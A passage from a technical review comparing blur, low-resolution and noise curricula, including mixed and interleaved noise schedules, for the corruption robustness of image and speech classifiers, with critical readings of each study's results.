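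### The Visual Acuity Curriculum

In all these falling schedules, training ended on sharp images alone. Raj and Gandhi noticed that their network's performance on blurred images dropped steeply once it moved on to clean ones, and their method, the Visual Acuity Curriculum, therefore uses replay to keep some blur until the end. It works as follows:

1. Reserve the first fifth of the epochs for blurred images.
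2. Choose the strongest blur to suit the image size: $\sigma=2$ for CIFAR-10 and $\sigma=8$ for the larger pictures of ImageNet-100.
3. Divide the reserved epochs into stages, halving $\sigma$ and doubling the length of the stage each time. On CIFAR-10 this gives the schedule of 13, 27 and 160 epochs at $\sigma=2$, 1 and 0. On ImageNet-100 it gives 1, 3, 5 and 11 epochs at $\sigma=8$, 4, 2 and 1, then 80 sharp.
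4. In stage $k$, draw a blur width for each picture from those used so far. If stage $j$ lasts $n_j$ epochs, the probability of its width is

$$p_j=\frac{n_j}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}n_i},\qquad j\le k.$$

5. Blur the picture and train on it as usual.

In the second CIFAR-10 stage, 32.5% of images are still blurred with $\sigma=2$. In the last stage, 6.5% have $\sigma=2$, 13.5% have $\sigma=1$ and 80% are sharp. Raj and Gandhi's pseudocode uses only the word "sample" for choosing the widths, and an implementation that drew them uniformly would blur two thirds of the images in the last stage.

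Replay nearly doubles the exposure, from 53 to about 104, and 42 of that falls in the last 160 epochs. Training therefore ends as a mild form of mixed-severity training, and the benefit could come from this late exposure as much as from the blurred start. A control that blurred a fifth of the images throughout training came within half a point of the full method's average corruption error.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average corruption error from 25.0% to 18.8% and raised clean error from 5.2% to 6.9%, averaged over three runs. In single runs on ImageNet-100, the corruption error fell from 53.7% to 49.2%, while clean error rose from 13.1% to 15.2%. On CIFAR-10, the network makes about a third more mistakes on clean images with the method than without it, though Raj and Gandhi call the loss on clean images marginal. Clean error rose by 0.6 to 5.0 points in all seven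 combinations of network and dataset they tried.

More blur at the start makes the trade-off between corruption error and clean error steeper. When Raj and Gandhi lengthened the blurred phase from 5% to 40% of training, corruption error fell from 19% to 17.3%, but clean error rose to 9.0%. On ImageNet-100, raising the initial $\sigma$ from 4 to 16 increased clean error from 14.2% to 17.5%.

The gains on CIFAR-10 covered most corruption types, including Gaussian and impulse noise, snow, frost, and defocus and glass blur. The network did worse on changes in brightness and contrast. Raj and Gandhi suspect that the curriculum removes the sparse details in dim pictures, but did not test this.

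### Blurred features, low resolution and reweighted losses

Raj and Gandhi compared their curriculum with three other strategies for training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The conventional network's scores differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate set of results. The last column gives the share of adversarial attacks that succeeded. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Training | Clean error | Average corruption error | Attack success |
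|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.43% | 24.60% | 54.31% |
| FixRes | 5.49% | 27.21% | 59.24% |
| Curriculum by Smoothing | 5.79% | 27.87% | 46.23% |
| SuperLoss | 5.74% | 27.07% | 58.44% |
| Visual Acuity Curriculum | 6.63% | 17.58% | 50.37% |

FixRes trains on lower-resolution images and then fine-tunes at higher resolution. SuperLoss adjusts each image's weight in the loss according to its difficulty, to keep the network from overfitting to outliers. Raj and Gandhi write that both methods improved clean accuracy, but in Raj and Gandhi's own results both have a higher clean error than conventional training.

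The seven-point lead on corrupted images is over three weak methods. All three did worse on corrupted images than conventional training, and none was designed mainly for robustness to corruption. The control with constant blur is a more informative comparison, and the lead over it is half a point.

Curriculum by Smoothing is the closest relative, because it also starts with strong blur and reduces it. The difference is that it blurs the feature maps, the grids of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Sinha, Garg and Larochelle (2020), in *Curriculum by Smoothing*, insert a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$ after each convolution with weights $w$:

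$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{pool}(G_\sigma * (w * x))\big).$$

On the CIFAR datasets, the smoothing parameter $\sigma$ starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% every five epochs. The rationale, which concerns the network more than the image, is that untrained weights fill the feature maps with noise, and smoothing suppresses it until the weights improve.

Sinha and colleagues report that smoothing raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 87.1% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.9% to 71.0% on ImageNet. But Raj and Gandhi's conventional ResNet-18 reaches 94.6% on CIFAR-10, and smoothing lowers it to 94.2%. The gain may therefore depend on a weak baseline.

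Sinha and colleagues also tried blurring the images instead of the feature maps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 80.0%, seven points below conventional training, and they concluded that image blur removes information the network needs. Raj and Gandhi's training method reduced clean accuracy by only about one point in the comparison above. The two groups used different blur schedules and training settings, and neither tested which difference matters.

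### Low-resolution pre-training

In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the coarse-to-fine idea to DINOv2, the self-supervised method that Lu and colleagues also used. For the first 75% of epochs, they shrink every crop to half its width and height, for example from 224 to 112 pixels. They then reset the optimiser and train at full resolution for the remaining 25%. In this second stage, they also replace a random square of each picture with Gaussian noise.

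For a medium-sized vision transformer on the full ImageNet, training time fell from 16.6 to 10.3 days, a factor of 1.6, and arithmetic operations (FLOPs) by a factor of 2.25. The saving comes from using smaller images, because halving the width and height leaves a quarter as many patches to process, so Gaussian blur at full size would save nothing. Zhang and colleagues report in one place that the baseline ran for 250 epochs and in another that it ran for 200. If 250 is right, some of the saving comes from training for fewer epochs.

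The faster network had a clean accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 77.8% for the baseline, and an average error on ImageNet-C of 56.7%, compared with 56.5%. At this scale, the method speeds up training but barely changes robustness.

The separate effects of resolution and noise appear in smaller experiments on ImageNet-100, where corrupted accuracy is the mean over 19 corruption types.

| Pre-training | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
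|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 200 | 73.5% | 39.3% |
| Full resolution, noise patches | 200 | 74.1% | 44.9% |
| Low resolution first | 200 | 78.4% | 46.6% |
| Low resolution first, noise patches | 200 | 78.4% | 52.9% |
| Full resolution | 250 | 78.6% | 46.8% |

At 200 epochs, the low-resolution start adds 7.3 points of accuracy on corrupted images, the noise patches add 5.6, and the two together add 13.6. But compared with the 250-epoch baseline, the low-resolution start alone improves accuracy on neither clean nor corrupted images. It seems to help the network learn faster, and accuracy on corrupted images improves along with accuracy in general. The optimiser reset may account for part of the speedup, as a learning-rate restart did for Lu and colleagues. Clean accuracy also rises by 5.1 points from the 200-epoch baseline to the 250-epoch one, a large enough gain to suggest that the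 two differ in more than training length.

The full method improves on the longer baseline by 6.0 points, mostly because of the noise patches. The four types of noise in the test contribute 5.2 of those points, while the average gain on the other 15 corruption types is 1.1 points. Training on Gaussian noise and then testing on noise measures the narrow kind of robustness that Hendrycks and Dietterich's rules are meant to exclude.

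The low-resolution start also changed which corruptions the network handled well, and the changes were nearly the opposite of those from Raj and Gandhi's curriculum. Compared with the 250-epoch baseline, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.2% on contrast and by smaller amounts on brightness, fog and frost. It fell from 32.1% to 29.6% on Gaussian noise and from 44.4% to 41.9% on Gaussian blur. Zhang and colleagues conclude that late training on sharp images left the network relying more on fine detail.

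This is hard to reconcile with the claim that starting with coarse images makes a network rely on coarse structure. Replay is a plausible reason for the disagreement, since Raj and Gandhi kept blurring a fifth of the images after the switch, while Zhang and colleagues blurred none. If so, the images at the end of training matter more than those at the beginning. The experiments also differ in architecture, training method and kind of degradation, so this explanation remains a guess.

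### Starting with the noisiest speech

The best-known falling schedule for noise comes from speech recognition, in Braun, Neil and Liu's *A Curriculum Learning Method for Improved Noise Robustness in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016). They measure noise by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where a higher number means cleaner speech. They start training at 0 dB, their noisiest level, where the noise is as powerful as the speech. When the validation error has not improved for five epochs, they add the next level, 5 dB, to the training set, and so on up to 50 dB.

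The schedule starts with the noisiest speech and gradually adds cleaner speech while keeping the noisy levels, so it ends as mixed-severity training. Braun and colleagues compared it with mixing noise levels at random from the start and with the reverse order, from cleanest to noisiest. The table gives word error rates, roughly the percentage of words wrong, for speech with added pink noise.

| Training | Clean speech | 50 to 0 dB | 0 to −10 dB |
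|---|---|---|---|
| All levels mixed throughout | 13.6% | 16.6% | 64.7% |
| Noisiest first | 15.9% | 18.1% | 59.5% |
| Cleanest first | 14.6% | 17.8% | 66.3% |

Starting training with the noisiest speech improved recognition only in heavy noise and made it worse for clean speech. The reverse order, which starts with the cleanest speech and gradually adds noisier speech, did no better than mixing noise levels throughout training. Braun and colleagues suggest that strong noise lets the network explore more possible weights before speech starts to guide training.

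A simpler explanation is the amount of heavy noise each network trains on. A network that starts at 0 dB and keeps that level in every stage gets much more of it than one that mixes all levels evenly, so it should do better in heavy noise and worse on clean speech. It also trained for about 240 epochs, against at most 150 for the mixed run, although Braun and colleagues report that the other runs had stopped improving before then. Their headline reduction of up to 31.4% in word errors is measured against an older baseline whose noise stayed fixed throughout training. Compared with fresh random mixing, the schedule reduced errors by only 3% to 4% over the range from 20 to −10 dB.

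### Easy to classify and simple in content

Curriculum learning puts easy examples first, and both camps say they do this. Zhang and colleagues treat low-resolution images as the easy ones. Raj and Gandhi say that blurred images are harder to classify, and Braun and colleagues admit that starting with noisy speech seems counter-intuitive for the same reason.

An image can be easy because a classifier rarely gets it wrong, or because it contains little detail to learn. A blurred frog is easy only in the second sense, since it has little detail but is hard to tell from a blurred toad. If training should go from easy to hard, blurred images belong late in training under the first definition and early under the second.

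Noise both hides the object and adds fine detail unrelated to the label. The argument about coarse structure therefore supports starting with blur or low resolution, but not with noise.

Bengio and colleagues' formal definition also leaves the direction open. It requires that no example's weight ever fall, a condition met both by a ramp that widens from clean images and by Braun and colleagues' schedule, which widens from the noisy end. Raj and Gandhi's replay rule also meets this condition, because the weight $n_j$ of each blur width stays fixed once that width has entered training.

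### Critical learning periods

The main objection to early blur is that the network may never recover from it. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an all-convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 pixels square and enlarged again, which removes patterns finer than about eight pixels. After $t_0$ epochs they switched to the original images and trained for 160 more, so every network had as many epochs on sharp images as one that never trained on blur.

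If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of a network trained without blur. A 40-epoch period of blur raised the error most when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and later periods had little or no effect. A ResNet-18 also had a critical period, as did networks trained at a constant learning rate, so learning-rate decay cannot fully explain the effect.

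Early training on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels did less harm than blur, and networks recovered from it quickly. Replacing every picture with white noise also did less harm, although white noise contains no information about the objects. Achille and colleagues explain that networks learn nothing about pictures from noise but wrongly learn from blur that pictures have no fine detail.

Fisher information, which measures how much a network's output changes when its weights change slightly, rose quickly at the start of normal training and then fell. It was high during the same period in which blur did the most damage. Most of the information was in the middle layers when the network trained without blur, but in the top layer when early training used blurred images. If the blur ended too late, the information no longer moved back to the middle layers.

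Adding layers made the damage worse. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) also describes greater permanent impairment in deeper networks, even when training continued for 180 epochs after the blur ended. Katzhendler and Weinshall trained one network on blurred faces for 250 epochs, then gave it the same 500 epochs of mixed training as a second network. The first network ended up less accurate despite its longer training.

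Raj and Gandhi reply that early blur slightly lowers accuracy on clean images but raises accuracy on corrupted images by more. For an all-convolutional network, clean error rose from 6.1% to 6.8%, while the average corruption error fell from 31.2% to 27.8%. They accept that the critical-period hypothesis holds for clean accuracy but deny that this makes early blur harmful overall.

The two sets of results are compatible. Achille and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images, so a network they count as damaged might still do better on noisy ones. Raj and Gandhi's blurred phase also ends at epoch 40, about when the severe damage begins, and 27 of its epochs use mostly the weaker blur. A brief blurred start may even help in some tasks. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports that it gave a lasting advantage to a network that learned broad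 categories before narrow ones.

One of Raj and Gandhi's own controls, however, appears to show lasting damage. After 20 epochs at $\sigma=2$ and 180 epochs on sharp images without replay, the network's clean error was 20.2%, much higher than Achille and colleagues' results would suggest for such a short period of blur. Raj and Gandhi attribute this to forgetting, but forgetting how to recognise blurred images would not by itself cause mistakes on sharp ones.

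## The case for mixing or alternating severities

Networks trained in stages tend to forget what they learned in earlier stages, which is why Cai and colleagues added batch mixing and Raj and Gandhi added replay. Other researchers skip the stages and train on both clean and corrupted images throughout, either mixed within each batch or in alternating epochs.

### One noise level or several

The main early evidence on mixing dates from 2020 and 2021. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on clean ImageNet images. They left half of each batch clean and added Gaussian noise to the other half. In some runs they used the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every noisy image, and in others they drew $\sigma$ for each noisy image at random from a small set.

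The best single value was 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The best set was {0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38}, the values ImageNet-C uses for its five severities of Gaussian noise. The table gives error percentages, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Fine-tuning | Clean error | All 15 corruption types | 12 types other than noise | 3 noise types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
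| None | 23.9 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 73 |
| One noise level, 0.5 | 24.1 | 50.6 | 52.9 | 41 |
| Five noise levels | 23.9 | 50.8 | 54.8 | 35 |

Rusak and colleagues concluded that a single well-chosen level is enough, and that sampling several levels makes the network less robust to corruptions other than noise. The network trained on five levels makes fewer mistakes on noisy images, as expected when the training levels are also the test levels, but more mistakes on blur, weather and digital corruptions. These differences almost cancel, so the networks trained on one level and on five nearly tie over all 15 types.

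The average amount of noise also differs: over all images, including the clean half, the mean $\sigma$ is 0.25 with a single level and 0.10 with five levels. Weaker noise could explain the poorer transfer of five-level training to other corruptions just as well as variety could. The "single level" is also a mixture of two severities, because half the images are clean.

Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, but fine-tuning on speckle noise, which is not, still lowered the error over all 15 from 60.8% to 53.6%.

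Rusak and colleagues then trained a second network to generate noise that caused as many mistakes as possible, and trained the classifier against it. Half of each batch was clean, 30% had noise from the current generator and 20% had noise from earlier versions of it. The average corruption error was 48.9% with the earlier noise and 51.1% without it. They also tried a rising schedule, in which the noise grew as the classifier became more accurate. They saw no improvement and kept the size fixed, but they report this only in a footnote, without figures.

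### Overfitting to one noise level

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed why the clean half of the batch matters in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021). They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with Gaussian noise on either every image or half of them. For each method, they picked the $\sigma$ that gave the lowest error on the test corruptions. All figures in the table are error percentages.

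| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 4.9 | 25.4 | 13.4 | 52.5 |
| Noise on every image | 7.5 | 19.5 | 13.6 | 53.3 |
| Noise on half the images | 6.8 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 44.8 |

To find the cause, they added noise of different strengths to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and measured the loss. The network trained with $\sigma=0.05$ on every image had its lowest loss at a strength just below 0.05, and higher loss on stronger noise, weaker noise and clean images. They call this $\sigma$-overfitting, meaning the network has fitted the strength of the noise as well as its type.

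The explanation is geometric. Think of the noise as a list of $d$ random numbers, one for each colour value in the picture. The length of that list, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is close to

$$\sigma\sqrt{d},$$

and the larger $d$ is, the less the length varies in proportion. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so noise with $\sigma=0.05$ has a length of about 2.77, give or take roughly 1%. Nearly every noisy training picture therefore lies at the same distance from its original. The training loss says nothing about pictures closer in, and the clean picture is at distance zero.

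On CIFAR-10, the best $\sigma$ was 0.05 with noise on every image and 0.1 with noise on half. The average $\sigma$ over all images is therefore 0.05 in both cases, yet the half-noisy training had an average corruption error 4.5 points lower. This unplanned comparison is useful, but it depends on measuring exposure by average $\sigma$. If exposure is the sum of $\sigma^2$, the half-noisy training has twice as much.

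The ImageNet-100 comparison is less informative because the 8.5-point difference is between a model trained with almost no noise and one trained with a great deal of it. When every image had noise, the best noise level was 0.001, the weakest that Kireev and colleagues tried, and even that slightly raised the corruption error. When half the images had noise, the best level was 0.5.

Leaving half the images clean did not completely solve the problem either. A network trained on ImageNet-100 with $\sigma=0.5$ on the other half did worse between the two strengths it had trained on than at either of them. Its loss peaked near $\sigma=0.2$, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at 0.45. An obvious remedy is to draw $\sigma$ from the whole range, as Yin and colleagues do. Kireev and colleagues describe that approach as a compromise between their two schemes but did not train a network with it.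 Training with Rusak's five levels, which also fill the gap, did lower the error on noise.

Adversarial training does not seem to need clean images in the batch. When Kireev and colleagues limited the attack to very small changes, the average corruption error on CIFAR-10-C was 17.3% when every training image was attacked and 17.6% when half were. An attack searches for the worst change within its limit, so the training loss covers small changes as well as large ones. The case for keeping clean images is therefore strongest for random noise of a fixed strength.

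Mixing can also extend to the type of noise. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with several kinds of random pixel noise, some of which change a few pixels completely while others change every pixel slightly. The average corruption error, here over 19 types, was 51.3% after standard training and between 43.1% and 48.9% after training with one kind of noise at one strength setting. Drawing at random from nine kinds and ten strengths of each lowered it to 39.7%, and drawing from just three of those kinds lowered it to 39.3%.

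In Siedel and colleagues' experiment, unlike in Rusak's, training on varied noise also reduced error on other corruptions. On the test without the noise types, the error was 46.2% after standard training, 44.2% after training with the best single noise and about 41.8% after training with either mixture. Clean error rose from 23.2% to 27.5% with the nine-kind mixture and to 26.0% with the three-kind one. Because Siedel and colleagues varied the type and strength together, their results do not show how much of the gain came from mixing severities.

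### The share of noisy images

Mixing clean and corrupted images throughout training still requires choosing what share to corrupt. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) tested nine shares from 0% to 100%. The study trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, impulse noise or Gaussian blur, each at three strengths, and repeated every run ten times. Impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, replaces random pixels with the lowest or highest possible value.

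Corrupting a small share of the training images greatly improved accuracy on corrupted test images. A network trained only on clean images classified about 25% of test images correctly when impulse noise affected 20% of the pixels in each one. With noise in 10% to 20% of the training images, accuracy rose to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 91% and 92%. For blur with $\sigma=2$, the same shares raised accuracy from about 20% to above 80%. Raising the share above roughly 10% made little further difference.

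These figures are for tests with the same corruption, at the same strength, as in training, which is the easiest case for a network that overfits to one noise level. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues did not test on CIFAR-10-C or on any corruption absent from training. A share of 10% may well be enough to learn one known camera defect, but it is unclear whether it is enough for unforeseen corruptions. The successful mixtures in the experiments above used noise on half the images or more.

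### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

An interleaved schedule separates the clean and noisy images in time instead of mixing them in each batch. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, define the strength of the noise in epoch $t$ as

$$N(t)=I(t)\,\sigma_t,\qquad I(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t \bmod (P+L)\ge P,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

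Here $P$ is the number of clean epochs in each cycle, $L$ is the number of noisy ones, and $\sigma_t$ is the strength of the noise when it is on. The switch $I(t)$ is a square wave that alternates between 0 and 1. With $P=5$ and $L=1$, their usual choice, epochs 0 to 4 are clean, epoch 5 is noisy, epochs 6 to 10 are clean, and so on. Every image in a noisy epoch gets noise. By the formula, a run of 100 epochs has 16 noisy ones, although they count 20 for $P=5$.

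Mixing or alternating severities is again meant to prevent forgetting, by returning the model regularly to both kinds of image. Wiemann and colleagues also cite research showing that students remember more when they alternate between topics than when they practise one at a time.

Single runs on CIFAR-100 illustrate the effect of alternating ten clean epochs with five in which impulse noise replaces 65% of pixel values. Accuracy on clean test images drops sharply when a noisy phase begins, then recovers and ends up higher than after training on clean images alone. Stopping during a noisy phase gives better accuracy on noisy images than training on noisy images alone. The result therefore depends partly on where in the cycle training stops.

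### What noise adds to the loss

Wiemann and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to work out what the noisy epochs reward. Let $\ell(\theta,x)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on picture $x$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the noise makes to the picture. For small changes,

$$\ell(\theta,x+\delta)\approx \ell(\theta,x)+\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta.$$

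The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the pixels change. Both are computed with the weights held fixed.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ is as likely to raise a pixel as to lower it, so the middle term averages to zero. The noise in one pixel is also independent of the noise in the next, and only the diagonal of $H$ survives:

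$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta,x+\delta)]\approx \ell(\theta,x)+\frac{I(t)\,\sigma_t^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, the sum of the diagonal entries, measures total curvature. It is large if the loss is low on the clean picture and climbs steeply in every direction around it. Minimising the average loss then pushes the network towards a flatter loss around each training picture.

Impulse noise behaves differently because its average effect is not zero. In this case $\sigma_t$ is the probability that the noise replaces pixel value $x_i$, and the new value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. On average, the pixel changes by $\sigma_t(\tfrac12-x_i)$, so bright pixels become darker and dark ones brighter. The average squared change is $\sigma_t(\tfrac12-x_i+x_i^2)$. Putting both into the expansion gives

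$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta,x+\delta)]\approx \ell(\theta,x)+I(t)\,\sigma_t\sum_i\left(\tfrac12-x_i\right)\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}+\frac{I(t)\,\sigma_t}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\left(\tfrac12-x_i+x_i^2\right).$$

The first sum is the first-order term that Gaussian noise lacks. Its weight is zero for mid-grey pixels and largest for black and white ones. The second sum is again a curvature penalty, but it gives black and white pixels twice the weight of mid-grey ones (½ against ¼).

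The first-order term is the change in loss when the whole picture fades slightly towards grey, so it favours a network that tolerates a loss of contrast, and it can be negative. Wiemann and colleagues describe it as a form of Jacobian regularisation, a penalty on the size of the gradient, but this goes too far. They show that the term can never exceed the length of the gradient multiplied by the length of $\tfrac12-x$. The term can be small even when this limit is large, so keeping the term low does not force the gradient to be small.

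The formula for impulse noise also omits the off-diagonal entries of $H$ because they scale with $\sigma_t^2$ instead of $\sigma_t$. That is reasonable for light noise, but at the highest level used, 0.65, $\sigma_t^2$ is 0.42. Neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so these entries may not cancel out. A Taylor expansion is also reliable only for small changes, and noise at this level replaces most of the picture.

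The derivation explains why the two kinds of noise might have different effects, but not why the noise should alternate with clean images. $I(t)$ only turns the penalties on and off, so for given weights, the average penalty over a whole cycle is the same as in mixed training with the same share of noisy images.

### Rescaling the noisy gradients

The sudden switches cause a practical problem. Late in training, the gradients on clean images are small, and the first noisy batches produce gradients many times larger. Wiemann and colleagues therefore multiply each noisy update by

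$$p_t=f\cdot\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_{t-1},x)\rVert_2}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_t,\tilde x)\rVert_2}.$$

These gradients are with respect to the weights $\theta$, and $\tilde x$ is the noisy image. The numerator is the length of the clean gradient, averaged over the last clean epoch, and the denominator is the length of the current noisy gradient. The researcher chooses the constant $f$. Multiplying the noisy gradient by $p_t$ keeps its direction but sets its length to $f$ times the average clean length. If the clean gradient had a length of 0.5, the noisy one has a length of 2 and $f$ is 0.4, then $p_t$ is 0.1 and the noisy gradient shrinks to 0.2, which is 40% of the clean length.

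The rule fixes the length of a noisy step exactly in ordinary gradient descent, but only approximately in AdamW, the optimiser used in the CIFAR-100 experiments. This is because AdamW already adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients.

### Results on CIFAR-100

Wiemann and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet from random weights for 100 epochs with $f=0.4$ and averaged the results over five seeds. They combined interleaved noise with several existing methods, including sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed copies of each image. The table gives error percentages, and its last column leaves out the noise corruptions.

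| Training | Clean error | Average corruption error | Without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| AdamW, Gaussian noise | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| AdamW, impulse noise | 24.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| SAM | 25.0 | 52.3 | 46.2 |
| SAM, Gaussian noise | 24.8 | 46.3 | 43.7 |
| SAM, impulse noise | 24.7 | 48.2 | 42.4 |
| AugMix | 25.2 | 36.9 | 34.6 |
| AugMix, Gaussian noise | 24.9 | 35.3 | 33.9 |
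| AugMix, impulse noise | 24.3 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

With AdamW alone, training with Gaussian noise lowers the average corruption error by 5.1 points. The error on corruptions other than noise falls by 3.9 points, and these corruptions account for about three fifths of the overall gain, so the network has learned to handle more than the noise it trained on.

The gain from Gaussian noise shrinks to 1.6 points when it is added to AugMix, and about two thirds of that comes from the noise types. AugMix alone lowers the error by 15.7 points, so the choice of augmentation matters far more here than whether noise alternates with clean epochs.

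The improvement on clean images is more surprising, because most of the noise training described so far made clean error worse. The improvement is small, a fall from 25.7% to 24.9%, which is about twice its standard error. However, clean error did not rise in any of the ten combinations of noise and base method on CIFAR-100, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Results on ImageNet are less consistent, and the better type of noise differs between a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

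A separate experiment varied $P$, the number of clean epochs between noisy ones, with $L=1$.

| $P$ | Noisy epochs | Gaussian, clean error | Gaussian, corruption error | Impulse, clean error | Impulse, corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always noisy) | 100 | 43.4 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 56.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 25.3 | 48.8 |
| 2 | 33 | 26.0 | 43.9 | 25.3 | 49.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 25.0 | 46.3 | 24.9 | 50.4 |
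| 10 | 10 | 24.9 | 47.5 | 25.4 | 51.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 25.5 | 50.6 | 25.5 | 51.8 |
| Never noisy | 0 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 25.7 | 52.6 |

Training with constant noise is a poor choice even for classifying corrupted images. Replacing every second noisy epoch with a clean one halves the network's exposure to noise, yet for Gaussian noise it lowers the corruption error by 8.4 points and the clean error by 15.1. This agrees with what Kireev and colleagues found within batches, and is the best evidence in these experiments that a network needs clean images throughout training. However, the constant-noise runs had no clean gradient to scale by, so they cannot have followed the same step-size rule.

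Wiemann and colleagues state that their main results use $P=5$, but their main figures for AdamW with Gaussian noise (24.9%, 47.5% and 43.2%) are identical to those for $P=10$ in this experiment. The run at $P=5$ has a corruption error of 46.3%. Either setting clearly beats training without noise, but a reader who wants to reproduce the 47.5% cannot be sure which to use.

### The price of rescaling

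Wiemann and colleagues call the rescaling a stabilisation technique. They also trained networks with other values of $f$ and without any rescaling, again on CIFAR-100.

| Rescaling | Gaussian, clean error | Gaussian, corruption error | Gaussian, without noise types | Impulse, clean error | Impulse, corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f=0.2$ | 25.0 | 47.2 | 43.7 | 25.0 | 50.6 |
| $f=0.4$ | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 | 24.9 | 49.3 |
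| $f=1.0$ | 25.6 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 25.0 | 48.4 |
| $f=2.0$ | 26.9 | 43.5 | 41.9 | 25.3 | 47.7 |
| None | 27.6 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 26.0 | 47.2 |

Without rescaling, the runs with Gaussian noise finish with a clean error of 27.6% and a corruption error of 43.1%. With rescaling at $f=0.4$, the clean error is 24.9% and the corruption error is 47.5%. Rescaling therefore lowers clean error by 2.7 points but raises corruption error by 4.4 points. For impulse noise, it lowers clean error by 1.1 points and raises corruption error by 2.1 points.

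Most of that increase in error is on the noise corruptions. The Gaussian-trained network's error on the three noise types, calculated from the published averages, rises from about 48% without rescaling to 65% at $f=0.4$, while its error on the other twelve types rises only from 41.8% to 43.2%. Someone who expects noisy images should probably omit the rescaling or set $f$ high, but it does little harm for someone who cares about clean images and unforeseen corruptions.

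These results suggest that rescaling serves more to control how much the noisy images count than to protect training from spikes in gradient size. The spikes do occur, but the runs without rescaling still produced usable networks, with standard errors of no more than 0.2 points. Changing how often noise appears has much the same effect as changing $f$. With Gaussian noise, $P=2$ gives a clean error of 26.0% and a corruption error of 43.9%, and raising $f$ to 1.2 gives 26.1% and 43.9%. The number of noisy epochs is therefore a poor measure of exposure when $f$ differs, because the same images change the weights less at a smaller step size.

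### Escape from sharp minima

Wiemann and colleagues attribute the gains to the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they do not. Networks in flat minima often do better on new data. They propose that each noisy epoch pushes the weights out of a sharp minimum, and the clean epochs that follow let them settle in a flatter one.

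They did not measure sharpness, and the test errors, gradient sizes and maps of influential image regions they report do not show whether the final minimum is flat. The curvature in their derivation does not show this either, because it concerns changes to pixels rather than weights, and they did not measure it in the trained networks.

The closest thing to a test is the comparison with SAM, which searches for flat minima directly. SAM lowers clean error from 25.7% to 25.0%, nearly as much as interleaved Gaussian noise does, and adding the noise to SAM lowers it by only another 0.2 points. One would expect this if both methods improved clean accuracy by finding flatter minima. But the evidence is weak, because any two methods that reduce overfitting might overlap in this way. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, also lowers clean error, to 24.9%, and adding Gaussian noise to Cutout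 gives no further gain.

The flat-minima explanation is weaker for corrupted images. SAM lowers the average corruption error by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error, while Gaussian noise lowers it by 5.1 points alone and by 6.0 when added to SAM. If flat minima were the reason for the robustness, SAM should have lowered the error more. Aizawa and Hayashi got a 1.7-point improvement from SAM on CIFAR-10-C, so flatness may contribute to the gain from noise, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

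The rescaling rule is also hard to reconcile with the idea that noisy steps help the network escape minima. It ties the length of a noisy step to the length of the last clean gradient, and clean gradients shrink as the weights approach a minimum. Noisy steps are therefore shortest when the network is closest to being trapped. The best value of $f$ for clean accuracy makes noisy steps less than half as long as clean ones, and longer steps increase clean error. Wiemann and colleagues reply that large steps carry the weights too far from good solutions, which is possible.

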